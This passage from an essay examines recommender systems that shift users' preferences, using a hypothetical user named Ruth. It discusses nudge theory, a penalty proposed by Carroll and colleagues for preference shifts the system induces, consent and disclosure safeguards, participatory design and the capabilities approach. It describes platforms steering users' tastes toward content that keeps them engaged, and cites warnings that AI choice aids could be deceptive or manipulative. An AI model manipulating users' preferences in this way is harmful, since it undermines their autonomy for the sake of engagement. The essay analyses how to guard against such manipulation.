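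That is equally true of a GPS device, so the objection doesn't settle much. Following each user's own ideals answers the worry that a designer will impose one ideal on everybody, but it doesn't answer Infante and colleagues, because Ruth has given the platform more than one destination. The platform has to guess which one she would rather want, while a GPS device can direct a driver to the beach without guessing whether he would rather be someone who preferred museums.

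### Manufactured endorsement

Sunstein's test works less well for people who had no clear preference beforehand. In one of his examples, a default setting gives Mary a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If the default had given her an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that too, so either plan passes by her own judgement. Sunstein replies that the test still rules out plans she would dislike, but he accepts that choosing between these two requires some direct inquiry into her welfare.

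A recommender can influence someone in this way every day for years. Suppose one platform would show Ruth two years of history videos and another would show her two years of angry celebrity feuds. She might come to endorse either feed. Asking for her reasons would help only a little, since the feed also supplies reasons. After hundreds of feud videos, she could explain at length what they reveal about fame. Her approval would be real, and on Frankfurt's view the taste could be fully hers, but her approval would be poor evidence that the platform had treated her well.

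Sugden adds that approval after a nudge can change with the context. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines Thomas reading a website that stresses the risks shortly before surgery and wishing he had refused. Ruth might likewise approve of her history habit when the app congratulates her on it, and regret it when a friend asks why she never watches anything fun.

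### Putting a price on changed preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose checking a recommender's influence before releasing it. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how the new system would change users' preferences. They then train the recommender to avoid changes they have no reason to trust.

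In their mathematics, uₜ is a list of numbers for what a user values at time t, and xₜ is a matching list that describes the item she chooses. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives xₜ·uₜ, the item's value to her. A recommender trained to maximize the total over time can find better items, but it can also shift her preferences towards something easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues therefore use this objective:

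Maximize the expected total of: xₜ·uₜ + ν₁(xₜ·u₀) + ν₂(xₜ·uₜʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ)

Here, u₀ is what the user valued at the start, and uₜʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ is what she would value by now if the system had shown her random items, a stand-in for how her tastes would have changed naturally. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much these two standards count. An item that scores well only because the system has changed her tastes gains little from the added terms.

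Suppose Ruth's platform is choosing between three feeds, each with one kind of content. The table uses invented values out of ten for a single moment a year from now, with both weights set to 1.

| Feed | Value by her tastes after a year of this feed | Value by her starting tastes | Value by her tastes after a year of random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| Celebrity feuds | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
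| History | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Feuds and history would tie for first place without the added terms, but with them gossip scores highest. The penalty prevents the platform from turning Ruth into a fan of feuds, but it also prevents it from helping her become a reader of history, and it favours the habit she wants to change. Feuds and history get the same total because the formula does not include what she wants to want.

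Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that keeps people's preferences fixed, and they acknowledge that their method will penalize some harmless changes. The random feed is meant to allow for natural development, but it isn't neutral, since if most of the catalogue is gossip, most of a random feed will be too.

Their framework leaves open which changes count as safe, so the platform could replace Ruth's starting tastes with the tastes she says she wants to have. If those were 9 for history, 3 for gossip and 0 for feuds, the totals would be 21, 16 and 12. The formula would then allow the growth she asked for while still discouraging the change she didn't ask for. But it would also depend on her describing a taste she doesn't yet have, and Callard gives reasons to think she can't fully do that.

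So far, the evidence comes from simulations. Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders trained for long-term engagement with and without the penalty. With it, the total value of the chosen items, measured by users' starting preferences, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Measured by their current preferences, which the study uses to represent engagement, the value fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this fall slight, but few companies would ignore a 30% drop in engagement. They also designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase engagement, and they had to assume a known relationship between preferences and choices. Real users may be much harder to model.

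### Safeguards, tested on Ruth

A good safeguard would let the platform help Ruth towards history but stop it from making her a fan of feuds. Prior consent does this if it is specific, because Ruth asked for history and never mentioned feuds. A clause in the terms of service about "discovering new interests" could cover both, but she may not have read it. Sugden thinks most consumers would admit that they don't read all the small print in their insurance contracts. Her consent should also expire, because she may no longer want what she asked for two years ago.

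Disclosure would let Ruth object in time. The platform could tell her, "You asked to become a more patient reader, so we are showing you longer pieces and less gossip." An honest notice that people who watch feuds for a month often start looking for more might put her off them. But an influence can still work on someone who knows about it, and the company would write the notices. Disclosure does more when it helps her choose for herself. *Misconceptions about nudges* similarly distinguishes educative nudges, such as calorie labels, from changes to how a cafeteria displays its food. A label with an essay's reading time would give Ruth information she could use to choose, unlike quietly steering her by moving the essay up her feed.

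A change to a feed is hard to reverse fully because the platform can quickly restore the old ranking but not the user's old tastes. After two years of feuds, Ruth may not want her old ranking back. The platform could bring back her earlier feed for a few weeks and then ask which she preferred, although her answer might still reflect habit.

A stricter rule would require her endorsement both before and after the change. An interest in history would pass if she wanted it at the start and is still glad of it later, but an interest in feuds would fail, however much she likes them by then, because she would have refused it at the start. The rule could also block changes that people later welcome. In another of Sunstein's examples, Jonathan enjoyed phoning friends while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He might well have refused the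 warnings in advance. Similarly, Ruth couldn't have endorsed Schütz's church music before she had heard of it. The platform could avoid this second problem by applying the rule only to sustained steering, so that it could recommend a single surprising item without permission. With that exception, endorsement before and after seems the best protection for an individual user, provided that the platform records her first answer before it starts to influence her.

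Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recommending With, Not For* that users, creators and others affected by a recommender should help to design it, especially if it is meant to do social good. They draw on participatory design, which began in Scandinavian labour movements as a way to give workers influence over workplace technology. Participation ranges from consultation, the weakest level, where designers ask people for their opinions, to co-production, the strongest, where participants have an equal say in the goals and outcomes and help to decide whether a system is fit to release.

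Most feed controls let people act within a system but give them no say in how it works. A slider lets Ruth ask for more history, while a seat on a design panel would let her argue that return visits don't prove a feed is good for people. Ekstrand and colleagues expect participatory design to start with small systems, because a panel small enough to manage can't easily represent users around the world. They also cite warnings about "participation-washing", participation that is mostly for show. Even a powerful panel could outvote Ruth if most members were happy with gossip in their feeds. Such a panel would be better suited to deciding what platforms may do to anyone's preferences than what Ruth endorses.

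### What people are able to do

Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, propose a standard based on Sen's capabilities approach rather than on satisfying preferences. The approach asks what people are really able to do and be, and whether they have the freedom "to choose a life one has reason to value". They reject engagement as a measure of welfare. They also distrust satisfaction surveys, because someone who has adapted to poor internet access may report being as satisfied as someone with a good connection.

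Under this approach, the platform would check whether Ruth can find a long essay easily, stop watching when she planned to, and move to another service without losing touch with her friends. If two years of feuds left her contented but unable to concentrate on a chapter, a satisfaction survey would miss the loss, but a check on her abilities could detect it. The approach is therefore useful against manufactured endorsement. It is also less intrusive than it may sound, because it doesn't require her to read anything. Preferring gossip one evening isn't a loss if she can still manage a difficult book.

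Somebody still has to decide which abilities matter. Sgarro and Ramachandran want people to settle this through public deliberation, and they think the approach suits social media and other online public spaces best. The participants might value the ability to read long books but not the ability to keep up with gossip, and the majority's idea of a good life would then replace the designer's. Sugden's approach avoids this by not ranking people's options, but it gives no special protection to the ability Ruth most fears losing.

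### Taking people at their word

A simpler rule would be for the platform to do what Ruth asks. If she types "more running", it shows her more running without having to work out whether her deeper self approves. She can also check whether the platform has complied more easily than she could check a claim about her deeper self. A company that earns money from the time she spends scrolling has a reason to conclude that her deeper self enjoys it. *Brave new world?* (2025) warns that AI systems that help people choose could be deceptive or manipulative, and calls for legal safeguards.

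A further reason comes from Sugden, who argues that if a policy is meant to correct people's errors on their behalf, they must first agree that they make those errors. Sunstein supports fuel-economy rules for cars partly because he thinks buyers give too little attention to running costs, and Sugden asks whether the buyers believe this about themselves. Ruth has said she wants more history, but she hasn't asked anyone to take away her gossip. A platform that removed it for her own good would be correcting an error she hasn't admitted to.

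People make careless requests, as Ruth did when she ticked opera because a colleague was watching. The harm is usually small, since she can untick it after a few dull evenings. A more serious problem is that most people state very few interests, so the platform has to choose the rest of the feed by some other standard.

A platform can take people at their word and still help them say more. After an interview, it could draft a request for Ruth, such as "more stories about people who had to decide without knowing what would happen", and leave her feed unchanged until she had edited and approved it. The suggestion might still influence her, but she could see what she was agreeing to and refuse it.
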